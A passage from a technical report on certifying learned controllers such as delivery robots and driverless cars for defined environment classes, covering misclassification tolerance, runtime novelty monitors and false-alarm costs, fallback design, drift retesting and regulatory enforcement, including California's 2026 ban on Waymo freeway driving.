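At a coal-fired power station, by contrast, an assessment had already identified the zones. It listed more than 1,100 faults in them, including about 300 motors and other electrical items not rated for their zone. When coal dust exploded two years later, the plant had corrected few of the faults. Investigators could not establish the cause of the first explosion. A better classification would have made little difference to those 300 items, although dust had also spread into areas with no zone or too mild a zone.

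In a third chemical accident, at KMCO in 2019, a pipe fitting ruptured and released a cloud of flammable gas. The CSB concluded that electrical equipment in a poorly sealed building nearby most likely ignited it. This is good evidence that unprotected equipment can ignite a release, but weak evidence that the building was in the wrong class, because area classification normally leaves major failures like a ruptured fitting to other safety studies.

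Investigators did not establish in any of these cases that a misclassified area caused the ignition. That doesn't show that misclassification is harmless, since an explosion often destroys the evidence of what started it. Accident reports also can't show how often misclassification leads to ignition, because that would require knowing how many areas are misclassified, including the many where no explosion has occurred.

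There is even less evidence from nuclear plants, where the corresponding error would be to treat a room as mild when a broken pipe could fill it with steam. The NRC (1996) found violations in the environmental qualification programme at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina, including a failure to identify and correct faults promptly. Those violations don't show that the plant had classed a harsh room as mild, and nobody appears to have published a rate for that error. Ordinary operation would not reveal it, because the room stays mild until an accident, whereas a robot in the wrong yard usually starts failing within days.

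### Learned systems that did worse elsewhere

Studies of learned systems provide better numbers, but they measure how much worse a system performs in a new setting. The evidence from explosion protection is about how people come to choose the wrong setting.

A well-known medical example is a program from the health-records company Epic that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the program, already widely used, on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often it gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Epic had reported between 76% and 83%, but they found 63%. Different definitions of sepsis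 may explain part of the gap. At the alert level they examined, the program missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all patients.

A certificate for "hospitals" would have covered both Epic's original sites and Michigan, so correctly assigning Michigan to that class would not have helped. The remedy is a narrower class or a local test. The same applies to the chest X-ray models that Salaudeen and colleagues tested on a new hospital system in 2025.

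In the 2026 studies, driving controllers that learned in Boston did much worse in Singapore. A correct assignment could have prevented these failures, because an assessor who checked which side of the road people drive on would have kept the controllers out of Singapore.

No regulator had certified any of these driving controllers, and the researchers moved them deliberately. The results therefore show what happens after a mistaken assignment, but not how often operators would make one. Learned controllers have no established misclassification rate because no official environment classes exist yet.

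### How much misclassification a certificate can tolerate

Without a known rate, a certifier can still work out how high it could be before the certificate stops being true on average. Let a be the failure rate inside the class, b the rate in the conditions that someone has mistaken for the class, and L the limit. If a share m of the trips recorded as in-class really take place in those other conditions, the overall rate is (1 − m)a + mb. It stays within the limit as long as

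m ≤ (L − a) / (b − a)

For the invented robot, a is 0.02%, b is 0.8% in open yards and L is 0.1%. The tolerance is 0.08/0.78, or about 10.3%, the same share found earlier.

The tolerance is much smaller when the unrecognised condition is more dangerous. If steam from a kitchen vent sometimes hides obstacles from the robot's camera, and the robot fails on 20% of trips through the steam, the tolerance falls to 0.08/19.98, or 0.4%. In a yard with 10,000 trips a year, that is 40 trips through steam, or less than one a week. An assessor who visited when the kitchen was closed would have no reason to suspect a problem.

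The tolerance also depends on how far the robot is below the limit, which the certificate doesn't reveal:

| True failure rate in covered yards | Tolerance for open-yard trips | Tolerance for trips through steam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 10.3% | 0.40% |
| 0.05% | 6.7% | 0.25% |
| 0.09% | 1.4% | 0.05% |
| 0.10% | none | none |

A robot in the last row could hold the same certificate as one in the first. The certifier can guarantee some tolerance for trips in open yards by testing to a stricter limit. Testing to half the limit takes about twice as many trips and allows up to 6.7% of trips to be in open yards. Guaranteeing the full 10.3% would require showing a failure rate below 0.02%, which takes 14,978 failure-free trips.

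Measured failure rates give an idea of how much misclassification is tolerable. One of the driving controllers had a collision rate of 0.01% in Boston and 0.51% in the hardest Singapore district. With a limit of 0.1%, about 18% of the runs recorded as Boston could be in that district. The margin is much smaller for one of the controllers that GS and colleagues tested, which failed on 2.9% of runs in clean conditions and 68.2% with noise in its actions and sensors. With a limit of 5%, only 3.2% of the runs recorded as clean could be noisy.

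An auditor can check whether the assignments are good enough by re-surveying a random sample of yards. If all the yards have equal traffic, 29 correct assignments in a row show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% are wrong. Showing that fewer than 0.4% are wrong takes 748 in a row, at the same confidence. Re-surveying is practical for catching mistakes that raise the failure rate moderately, but for rare and very dangerous conditions the certifier also needs other defences, such as a monitor on the robot that recognises steam and stops.

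#### Why the mix of sites matters

An assessor's error rate is not the same as the share of wrong certificates in use. Suppose that assessors mistake 5% of open yards for covered ones and 5% of covered yards for open ones, and that they work in two districts with 1,000 yards each:

| District | Really covered | Really open | Recorded as covered | Of these, really open | Robot's failure rate in yards recorded as covered |
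|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly covered | 700 | 300 | 680 | 15 (2.2%) | 0.037% |
| Mostly open | 200 | 800 | 230 | 40 (17.4%) | 0.156% |

The assessors are equally accurate in both districts, but the robot exceeds its limit only in the second. A mild class therefore needs more accurate assessors when few sites truly belong to it than when most do.

A second assessor helps a great deal if the two make independent mistakes. If the second district records a yard as covered only when both assessors agree that it is, it misclassifies about two open yards instead of 40. But two assessors who copy the same unsuitable example, or who both visit in dry weather, will tend to make the same mistakes.

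### The cost of too severe a class

These figures might lead a regulator to tell assessors to choose the more severe class whenever they are in doubt, but doing so has also caused problems in explosion protection. Ennis blames over-cautious zones for expensive equipment and operational difficulties. In the rooms that Swords and Oseman describe, most of the electrical equipment already met the requirements for Zone 1, so the extra cost came from other machinery and from measures to stop people building up static electricity. More maintenance jobs also need a formal permit when zones are larger.

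Reupke and Zeeuwen object to "blanket" zones, where the assessor gives a whole section of plant the zone required by its worst leak. They accept that this can be a sensible way to standardise equipment, but the assessor then loses the chance to locate and reduce the leaks. The same problem arises when the invented robot is considered for a yard with one uncovered corner. Recording the whole yard as open rules out using the robot anywhere in it, but if the assessor marks the corner on the drawing instead, the manager can reroute the robot or extend the roof.

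Over-classification can also make a site less safe if the alternative is worse than the robot. Suppose that hand-driven carts fail on 0.05% of trips in any yard. Over 10,000 trips, a covered yard wrongly denied a robot has five failures instead of two, while an open yard wrongly given one has 80 instead of five. By this count, one under-classification does as much harm as 25 over-classifications, so assessors should lean towards the more severe class but not always choose it.

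On these figures, the second assessor is worth having. In the mostly open district, requiring both assessors to agree would prevent about 38 under-classifications, each of which adds 75 failures a year, and cause about ten more over-classifications, each of which adds three. This would change if the carts were as unreliable as the robot is in open yards. A yard wrongly left with carts would then have 78 extra failures a year, and an open yard wrongly given the robot would have none.

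## Detecting in operation that a controller has left its class

Even a correctly classified site can temporarily leave its class, for example when wind blows rain under the roof of a covered yard or a lamp fails. A runtime monitor checks whether conditions are still inside the certified class. If they aren't, it triggers a fallback, such as stopping or handing control to a person.

### What a monitor can observe

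Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of monitor.

The simplest monitor checks the conditions declared on the certificate. The invented delivery robot could carry a light sensor and a rain sensor and compare its position with a map of the yard. Engineers can easily verify these checks, but the checks miss any condition that nobody listed or that no sensor measures. Dario and colleagues had this problem in their aircraft landing tests. They defined the permitted conditions as clear daylight and a normal approach path, but their data didn't include the weather, so their monitor could only check the path.

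A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares the sensor data with the training data. It may react to steam or a dirty lens even if nobody anticipated either. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list less obvious causes of unfamiliar data, such as a worn camera mounting that vibrates, or a program that sends temperatures in Fahrenheit to one designed for Celsius. They also note that an input within the declared conditions can be unfamiliar, such as a road sign that hardly appears in the training images. But the detector misses ordinary-looking inputs that the controller handles badly, and it rejects strange ones that the controller would have handled well.

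The third kind of monitor checks the controller's results. It might look for a planned path that jumps about, an obstacle that vanishes between one image and the next, or activity inside the neural network unlike what accompanies correct answers. This can reveal errors even in normal conditions. However, the monitor misses mistakes that the controller makes confidently and consistently, and it may react only after the controller has started to go wrong.

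Many detectors are themselves neural networks, and a certifier who relies on one must certify it as well as the controller. Christensen and colleagues, who derived class boundaries from operating data, left neural detectors out of their comparison because each would need its own training, assurance and operational design domain.

### From score to alarm

Dario and colleagues built a simple detector of unfamiliar images for a neural network that finds the runway during landing. It works as follows:

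1. For each training image, the program calculates four properties: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges.
2. It fits a curve, the beta distribution, to the values of each property.
3. It sets cut-offs at the extremes of each curve, for example at the outermost 1%.
4. During landing, it calculates the same four properties for each new image.
5. If any of them is outside its cut-offs, the program raises an alarm and the system discards the image.

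Suppose the delivery robot has the same detector, and 1% of its training images have a brightness below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a lamp fails and the brightness drops to 0.11, the detector raises an alarm even if the other three properties are normal. If the four properties are independent, flagging the lowest and highest 1% of each would also flag 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%, of ordinary images. The detector would miss an image that is unusual only in its combination of properties.

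The researchers tried this detector, a check of the approach path and a check of the network's internal activity on 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 new runways. The network made an error on 20.2% of them. The first three columns of figures are shares of all the images:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good images rejected | Share of rejected images with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
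| Approach path | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal activity | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors but rejected 41% of the images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The check of internal activity was clearly better than chance, and the other two were barely better. However, the check of the approach path is meant to detect departures from the permitted conditions, and the network often worked correctly despite them.

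The detector of unfamiliar images did better on images the researchers had degraded. With heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images and the detector rejected all of them. It also rejected nearly every image with light noise, although the network would have been right on 68% of those. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the detector caught less than a sixth of the network's errors.

### Why most alarms can be false

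Suppose the delivery robot spends 1% of its operating time out of class, which for simplicity means 100 trips in 10,000. A monitor catches 95% of those trips and gives a false alarm on 5% of the others. It raises 95 real alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are real. In general, if p is the share of trips out of class, s the share of those that the monitor catches and f the false-alarm rate, then

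share of alarms that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on p. At a badly assigned site with 10% of trips out of class, 68% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. At a well-assigned site with 0.1% of trips out of class, fewer than 2% would be real, and staff could soon learn to ignore the alarms.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more departures. The table assumes that the monitor's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for trips in class and one for trips out of class. It also assumes that the departures are into steam, where the robot fails on 20% of trips, and that every stop is safe and staff clear it in time for the parcel to arrive. The certificate allows 10 failures in 10,000 trips.

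| False-alarm rate | Departures caught, of 100 | Needless stops | Share of alarms that are real | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 | 990 | 9% | 2.2 |
| 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% | 2.9 |
| 1% | 83 | 99 | 46% | 5.3 |
| 0.1% | 58 | 10 | 85% | 10.4 |

Without a monitor, the robot would fail on about 22 trips. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate keeps failures well within the limit and causes a fifth as many needless stops as one with a 5% rate. At 0.1%, the monitor misses too many departures. If the robot were departing into an open yard, where it fails on 0.8% of trips, it would meet the limit without a monitor. The monitor's threshold should therefore depend on how dangerous the likely departures are.

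The unit of the false-alarm rate also matters. *EvoEye* (2026) presents a monitor for simulated self-driving cars and compares it with others at a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame. The monitor caught 15 percentage points more of the dangerous moments than the best rival in one scenario and 24 points more in another. But at ten frames a second, that rate means a false alarm every two seconds on average. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the machine reacts, which delays the reaction. This also prevents fewer false reactions than multiplying the rates would suggest, because neighbouring frames are so alike.

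#### The price of a false alarm

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated how many false alarms are affordable when each alarm stops a simulated robot arm and restarts its task. They measured all costs in resets and set the cost of a typical successful run at 0.1. Their formula amounts to

break-even false-alarm rate = failures per success × share of failures caught × saving per caught failure / cost of a false alarm

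For one controller and a monitor that watched for lack of movement, this gives a break-even false-alarm rate of 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090 / 1.24, or 1.0%. Above that rate, the operator would be better off without the monitor. The researchers had set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, and on new runs the rate was 7.25%. Even if a monitor stopped every failing run at the start, its break-even rate would be only 2.0% to 3.3%.

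These limits are so strict partly because every failure in the study was a timeout, so stopping early saved only time. If each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and stopping prevented it, the break-even rate would rise from 1.0% to about 11%, and the monitor would be worth having. Even on the same controller, a detector set for a 5% false-alarm rate gave false alarms on 26.5% of successful runs. An operator therefore can't rely on the set rate, on that controller or another, and needs to measure the rate in use.

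### Tests on robots and vehicles

Most recent tests measure whether a monitor predicts failures, not whether it detects that the controller has left its class. They are still useful evidence about the available techniques.

The results on real robots come from small samples. In *RoboMonitor* (2026), a monitor detected 15 of 18 failures over 40 trials of a packing task, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. It triggered no false recoveries, but with only 40 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 7% (at 95% confidence). In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor caught 8 of 11 failures on a stove task, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the robot. It gave one false alarm in eight successful runs, so the true rate could be from under 1% to over 50%. On a task with two cups, the monitor caught all six failures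 on the second cup but none of the four on the first, because those attempts ended before the robot reached any state that the monitor had learned to recognise.

Standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs did worse. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) scored monitors by averaging the share of failures they caught and the share of successes they did not flag, so guessing would score 50%. On a real robot, a common method that measures distance from the training data scored 68% on a task with cubes. It scored 78% on kitchen tasks like those used to set it up and 63% on new ones.

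Two studies suggest caution about high scores. Both score a monitor by the chance that it ranks a random failure above a random success, which is 50% for guessing. In the simulations by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, failing runs always lasted until the time limit, so counting steps alone scored 100%. When they looked only at the early part of each run, the movement monitor's score fell from 98% to 64%.

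In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested monitors on a driving planner. They counted a failure when the planned path was on average more than 2 metres from the correct one. A monitor trained on examples of failure scored 87% using the planner's internal signals. A similar monitor that used only the car's movement, the driving command and the planned path scored 92%, and adding the internal signals gave no clear improvement. The results were similar for a second network, which maps road lanes from camera images, where a failure meant an average error of more than half a metre. Measuring the unfamiliarity of this network's internal signals gave scores between 64% and 73%. A monitor trained on failures scored 78% using those signals, and one that used only the finished map scored 82.5%. Certifiers may therefore be able to build a monitor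 without access to a manufacturer's neural network.

### Limits on detecting arbitrary novelty

Better engineering won't fix some of these weaknesses. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a network trained to tell familiar things apart won't necessarily learn what distinguishes them from unfamiliar ones. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its internal features to detect pictures of dogs. The detector ranked dogs as more unfamiliar than the training categories only 54% of the time, because the features for dogs and cats overlapped. Using the classifier's uncertainty doesn't solve the problem, since the classifier can label a blurred cat with low confidence and label a dog as a cat with high confidence.

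Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove a more general limit. If a detector learns only from familiar examples, and we know only that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, no method can guarantee a low error rate in every case, however many examples it collects. Any finite set of examples has gaps, and we can't tell from the examples whether a gap contains other familiar inputs or unfamiliar ones.

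The problem becomes solvable with stronger assumptions. If some minimum distance always separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, a method exists that eventually learns to tell them apart. If the familiar inputs also fit in a region of limited size, a fixed number of examples is enough for every case. Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, likewise prove several impossibility results and then identify practical conditions under which those results don't apply.

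Many boundaries between environment classes have no such gap. A yard at 49 lux looks almost the same as one at 51, so a light meter monitors that boundary better than any novelty detector. Certifiers can also avoid the general problem by naming the departures that a monitor must catch and testing it on each one. If the monitor detects 59 staged bursts of steam in a row, certifiers can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of similar bursts. This doesn't guarantee that it will catch a kind of departure nobody staged.

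### What the fallback needs

Once the robot leaves its class, the certificate no longer covers the learned controller, so the fallback shouldn't depend on that controller. Zheng and colleagues recommend an established design, the Simplex architecture. The learned controller normally drives while a monitor watches it, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when necessary. On the delivery robot, the simpler controller could be a hand-written program that follows a stored path to a marked refuge, using wheel sensors and a laser rangefinder instead of the camera.

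The brakes, power supply and sensors that the fallback uses must work in whatever conditions triggered the alarm. If steam blocks the laser as well as the camera, the fallback can't check that its path is clear. Engineers therefore have to verify the fallback for a wider range of conditions than the class covers, which is feasible only because its task is much simpler than the learned controller's.

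The machine doesn't always have to stop completely. In the design by Bensalem and colleagues, the system can reduce the machine's autonomy, restrict its actions or bring it to a "minimal risk condition", such as standing still in a safe place. It can also hand over to a person, if someone is available and has time to understand the situation.

#### How much warning it needs

The robot needs 2 metres to stop from its top speed of 2 metres per second, including half a second's delay. The monitor in *RoboMonitor* takes up to 0.2 seconds to process each set of observations. If the robot had a similar monitor and waited for three alarms in a row, it would travel another 1.2 metres before reacting. Its total stopping distance of 3.2 metres would exceed its assumed obstacle detection range of 3 metres, so engineers would have to lower its top speed to about 1.9 metres per second.

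Reaching a refuge takes longer. At half a metre per second, the robot needs 20 seconds to reach a refuge 10 metres away, and the fallback has to keep working throughout. Some departures allow plenty of warning. If the tests went down to 40 lux, the class ends at 50 and the light fades by 1 lux a minute, the robot has ten minutes after leaving the class before it reaches untested conditions. A burst of steam gives no warning, so near the kitchen vent the robot has to be able to stop safely at any point.

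A warning is also useless if it comes too late for recovery. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues took failing runs of a simulated arm and restarted them from many saved points. Only 14 of the 66 runs had any point from which simply continuing had a good chance of success, and in those 14 the last such point was typically at step 44 of 220. The movement monitor's alarms came at step 133 on average. A scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, put down anything it held and backed away, raised the number of recoverable runs from 14 to 33. But with a weakened version of the controller, the same script reduced the number from 51 of 87 to 41. A certifier should therefore test a fallback with the controller and the class of environment it will be used in.

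#### When stopping is dangerous

An aircraft that loses its runway detector on final approach can't stop, so it has to climb away or land using other instruments. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. The delivery robot could block a fire exit or a forklift route if it stopped. Because rain reaches every robot in a yard at once, several might stop in the same doorway.

False alarms increase this risk because they trigger the fallback too. Suppose 2% of the delivery robot's stops lead to a collision. At the earlier table's false-alarm rates of 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.1%, the expected failures in 10,000 trips become 24, 15, 9 and 12, respectively. Only the 1% rate now meets the limit of 10. At the 5% rate, most failures come from needless stops, so making the monitor more sensitive would make the robot less safe.

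The tester can trigger alarms at random moments during trips and measure how often the resulting stops end in a collision. If 149 stops produce no collisions, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of such stops end in one.

### Slow changes and retesting

Conditions can also change too gradually for any single trip to look unusual. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how such changes affect a certified system. They studied selective prediction, in which a program answers only when it seems reliable enough and passes other cases to a person. Their program sorted users' written requests by purpose, and its certificate required at least 90% of its answers to be correct, a share called precision.

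In the original data, about 6% of requests were out of scope, meaning they fitted none of the program's categories. When the researchers raised that share to 30% and kept the old thresholds, precision fell to 0.753. They then reweighted the old data to match the new mix and reset the thresholds. With the exact proportions, this restored precision to 0.935, but the program answered only 45.5% of requests. An operator would normally have to estimate the proportions, and with estimates the program answered 68.7% of requests at a precision of 0.867, below the certified level.

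Another simulation changed which answers were right, turning some of the program's confident correct answers into errors. Reweighting can't repair this kind of change. At a severity of 5%, newly labelled data restored precision to 0.913, with the program answering about half of the requests. At 10%, no threshold could be certified, so the program answered nothing. At 2.5%, a monitor that checked a sample of outcomes detected the change only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes.

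The data are text requests, so the exact figures don't carry over to robots, but small changes in outcomes are hard to detect there too. Suppose the delivery robot's failure rate in a covered yard increases from 0.02% to 0.12%, just over the limit. Over 1,000 trips, the expected number of failures rises from 0.2 to 1.2. A rule to retest after two failures in 1,000 trips would catch this increase 34% of the time. A rule to retest after six failures in 10,000 trips would catch it 98% of the time, but in many yards 10,000 trips take a year. Both rules would give a false alarm about 2% of the time.

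Changes in conditions are often quicker to detect than changes in the failure rate, because failures are rarer. If the share of crowded trips rises from 2% to 8%, over the class limit of 5%, raising an alarm at 12 crowded trips in 300 would detect the change more than 99% of the time, again with about a 2% chance of a false alarm.

The monitor's alarms are useful here even if most are false. If a share A of trips triggers an alarm, the share out of class is roughly

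p = (A − f) / (s − f)

For the monitor that catches 95% of departures and raises false alarms on 5% of in-class trips, an alarm rate of 5.9% implies that 1% of trips are out of class. If the alarm rate climbs to 10%, that share has risen to about 5.6%. Both estimates assume that the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates haven't changed, so staff should check this by investigating a sample of alarms and some trips without one.

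What the operator does next depends on what has changed:

- If conditions have moved outside the class definition, the operator stops using the robot there until an assessor reclassifies the yard.
- If the mix has shifted within the class, the certifier can reweight the recorded results, with new trials only for situations that the tests hardly covered.
- If failures have increased but the recorded conditions haven't changed, the certifier has to retest the controller and look for a condition missing from the class definition.

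Hodge and colleagues recommend preparing a plan for responding to alerts before deployment, including the immediate action for each alert and how to assess its effect on safety. Bensalem and colleagues agree that sustained drift calls for new estimates of reliability. In the meantime, they would prefer a guarantee that weakens in proportion to the drift over one that lapses at the first departure from the certified class. For a robot in a yard, this might mean lowering the speed limit as the light fades. For software agents that follow written instructions, nobody yet has a good measure of how far a situation has drifted from the certified ones.

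## Policing use outside the certified class

A runtime monitor can't help if somebody switches it off or the operator deliberately sends the robot somewhere its certificate doesn't cover. Regulators therefore need ways to enforce a certificate's terms.

### Who bears each duty

Regulators of industrial equipment, vehicles and drones use seven main means of enforcement. The table applies them to the hypothetical delivery robot, which is certified only for covered yards.

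| Means | Who bears the duty | Use with the invented robot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | Manufacturer applies it, operator follows it | A label reading "covered yards only" | Staff can ignore it |
| Technical lock | Manufacturer | Software that refuses a trip into an open yard | Fails if the map or sensor is wrong |
| Permit condition | Regulator sets it, operator obeys it | A site permit that forbids trips beyond the gate | Somebody has to notice a breach |
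| Inspection | Operator, with spot checks by the regulator | A yearly check of the robot, the yard and the trip records | Covers only a sample |
| Incident reporting | Operator and manufacturer | A report of every collision and every trip outside the class | The person reporting may gain by keeping quiet |
| Withdrawal | Regulator or certifier | Loss of the certificate for one class or for all | Often comes after the harm |
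| Liability | Whoever a court finds responsible | Compensation for anyone the robot injures | Slow, and depends on proof |

Liability alone could deter use outside the certified class if operators always paid for all the damage. In the earlier invented figures, the robot saves its operator 60p a trip and each failure costs £500. In an open yard, where it fails on 0.8% of trips, each trip causes £4 of expected damage. Breaking the certificate is profitable only for an operator who pays less than 15% of that. An operator who pays 5% gains 40p a trip, or £400 over 1,000 trips. If inspectors catch one such operator in ten, the fine must exceed £4,000 to remove the gain.

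### Inspecting equipment in hazardous areas

IEC 60079-17, the international standard for inspecting electrical equipment in explosive atmospheres, has three grades of inspection. In a visual inspection, the inspector looks for obvious faults, such as a missing bolt, without using tools. In a close inspection, the inspector uses ladders and tools where necessary and can find a loose bolt. In a detailed inspection, the inspector opens the enclosure and can find a loose wire inside.

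The inspector also checks that the equipment suits the zone, gas group and temperature class of its location, and that nobody has modified it without authorization. Fixed equipment normally needs a periodic inspection at least every three years. Portable equipment needs one every year because people handle it roughly and move it around. A robot that collects samples from the ether bay would count as portable equipment.

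Australia's offshore safety regulator, now called NOPSEMA, described what its inspectors were finding in an undated alert issued under its former name, NOPSA's *Hazardous Area Electrical Equipment*. Some of the faults were cases of out-of-class use:

- fixed equipment with the wrong rating for its zone
- hand drills, lights and other portable equipment with no explosion-protection rating at all

Other equipment may have had the right rating when new but had since deteriorated. Inspectors found corroded motors and junction boxes, damaged seals, exposed wiring and missing labels. They also found poorly kept equipment registers and expired certification, which make both kinds of fault harder to trace.

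Most of the problems were on ageing facilities with poor maintenance, but inspectors also found wrongly rated equipment on newer ones. The operator has to name the relevant standards in the facility's safety case, comply with that safety case once the regulator accepts it, and maintain the equipment. NOPSA responded to failures with recommendations, improvement notices and, where a defect could be an immediate threat, prohibition notices. The alert shows that operators install the wrong equipment even under a mature regime, but it contains no counts, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

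An inspector can find a wrongly rated motor because it stays bolted in place, but a robot's trip into an open yard is over in minutes. If an operator sends the robot outside on ten of its 250 working days, an inspector who visits on one random working day has a 4% chance of picking one of those days. Inspecting trip records works better. If 1% of trips were outside the class, a random sample of 299 records would include at least one of them 95% of the time. This works only if the robot records its position and conditions on every trip and the operator can't edit the records.

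### California's freeway ban

In November 2026, California withdrew a commercially used learned controller's permission to operate in one kind of environment. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deploying driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses companies that carry paying passengers in them. Applicants must state their operational design domain (ODD) and get approval before they expand their operating area, according to an August 2026 decision approving a Waymo filing (CPUC, 2026).

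Waymo had opened freeways to public passengers in November 2025. In 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into lanes that road crews had closed:

| Incidents in 2026 | What happened | Who restricted freeway driving | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix | Six entries into planned works, past signs closing the ramp | Waymo | Better awareness of closures and response to them |
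| 18 May, San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Waymo | Finding and fixing the causes |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven closed-lane incidents | The DMV in California, Waymo elsewhere | In California, proof to the DMV of effective correction |

#### The first recall

Waymo described the spring incidents in a report it had to file with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to that report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the driving system sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and at other times gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. An internal Waymo committee restricted freeway driving on 19 May, the day after the Bay Area incidents, and the company decided on 8 June to issue a recall.

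Waymo recalled only the 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. The updated software was better at recognising construction zones, ranked them above other freeway hazards and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it identified planned closures and let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one.

Waymo started installing the update on 16 June, began resuming freeway operations on 25 June and finished updating the fleet by 29 June. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that public freeway rides started to return in late July.

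#### The ban and the second recall

The problem came back on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 while officers were running a traffic break, a manoeuvre that slows all the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

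The DMV imposed its restriction on 11 November. It applied to Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). In Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the department's spokesperson called driverless freeway operation an "imminent hazard to public safety" and blamed recurring entries into active construction zones. The spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the November incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the 18 May incidents, but did not specify who had imposed the restrictions. Waymo itself had imposed the restrictions described in the federal report.

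Waymo's driverless cars could still use surface streets. Paoletto reported that the company planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. Although the order applies only within the state, Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other freeway markets.

The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. In particular, the company has to prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions. The DMV has set no timetable.

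On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes and includes the eleven autumn incidents, none of which Waymo says caused a collision or injury. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy in late November, and its cars stay off freeways in the meantime.

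The other recall concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished the related software update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

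### What the California case shows

The ban shows that a regulator can withdraw one class and leave the others in force. The DMV had acted more broadly in October 2023, when it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise had to take all its driverless cars off California's roads. A regulator that can withdraw a single class can act earlier, because the company and its passengers lose less. The DMV seems to have intervened rarely in the past. An undated California Assembly document counted only two DMV actions against makers of driverless cars up to that time.

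A recall can also narrow the conditions of use instead of repairing anything. After problems with flooded roads in spring 2026, Waymo added weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April as an interim remedy, according to an NHTSA letter.

However, the hazard in November was a temporary condition inside a permitted class, much like the zone around a road tanker during filling, rather than freeways in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one freeway trip in 500 meets a closed lane and the car wrongly enters it one time in 20. The failure rate across all freeway trips is then 1 in 10,000, which might be within the limit for the class, but the rate at closed lanes, where road workers are exposed, is 1 in 20. Banning freeways would stop 500 trips for each encounter with a closure it prevented.

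A narrower rule, barring freeways only where a lane is closed, would require the car to recognise the closure, and its failure to do so was part of the problem. A ban on all freeways is easier to obey because maps show where freeways begin and end. When a controller can't reliably detect the boundary of a narrow class, the regulator may have to withdraw a broader class whose boundary the controller can detect.

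The ban also does not address similar hazards on surface streets, which have roadworks and police officers too. In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles after they repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Claims Journal reported that most of these violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed a fix. A street with a stopped school bus is still mapped as part of the permitted class, but for half a minute it requires different behaviour.

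The published figures don't show whether the June update made the cars safer. Waymo's reports describe thirteen entries in April and May and eleven incidents in the autumn, but they don't give the number of closures the cars passed correctly or the distance they drove on freeways. If Waymo drove many more freeway miles in the autumn, the rate per mile may have fallen.

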